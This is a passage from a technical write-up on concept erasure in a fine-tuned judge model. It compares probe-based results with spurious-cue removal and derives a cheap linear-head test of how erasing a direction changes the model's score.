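No published study appears to have run both erasures on a fine-tuned judge and compared the effects on its target accuracy, but several have done part of this. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) erased a correctness direction from five models, and probes that had reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.94 fell to about 0.5. In the same paper, removing 32 directions one after another with INLP still left an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.75, so the choice of erasure method matters. Ying and colleagues also scored their erasures with new probes. A probe has to fail when its information is gone, so neither experiment shows whether the model's output would have changed.

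For the cue, *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) presents a way to keep spurious correlations out of a model during training without removing the features behind them, and reports better results than earlier methods. This may produce a better judge, but it doesn't show what an existing judge relies on. Kirichenko and colleagues came closer to testing this when they replaced the backgrounds of bird photographs with plain grey and accuracy rose. However, they changed the images rather than the activations, and they did not erase the concept for comparison.

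A developer can try a cheap version first, because an output head is linear. Erasing $v$ at the last layer lowers the score $w^\top h + b$ by exactly

$$(w^\top v)\,\big(v^\top(h - \mu)\big).$$

This needs only the output head's weights and saved activations, so it takes minutes to compute for both directions. A large value for the cue and a value near zero for the concept would support the claim about the head. But a small value for the concept doesn't prove that the model ignores it, since earlier layers may have used the concept to compute a verdict that lies along another direction by the last layer. To detect that, the developer would have to erase the concept in those earlier layers and run the rest of the network.
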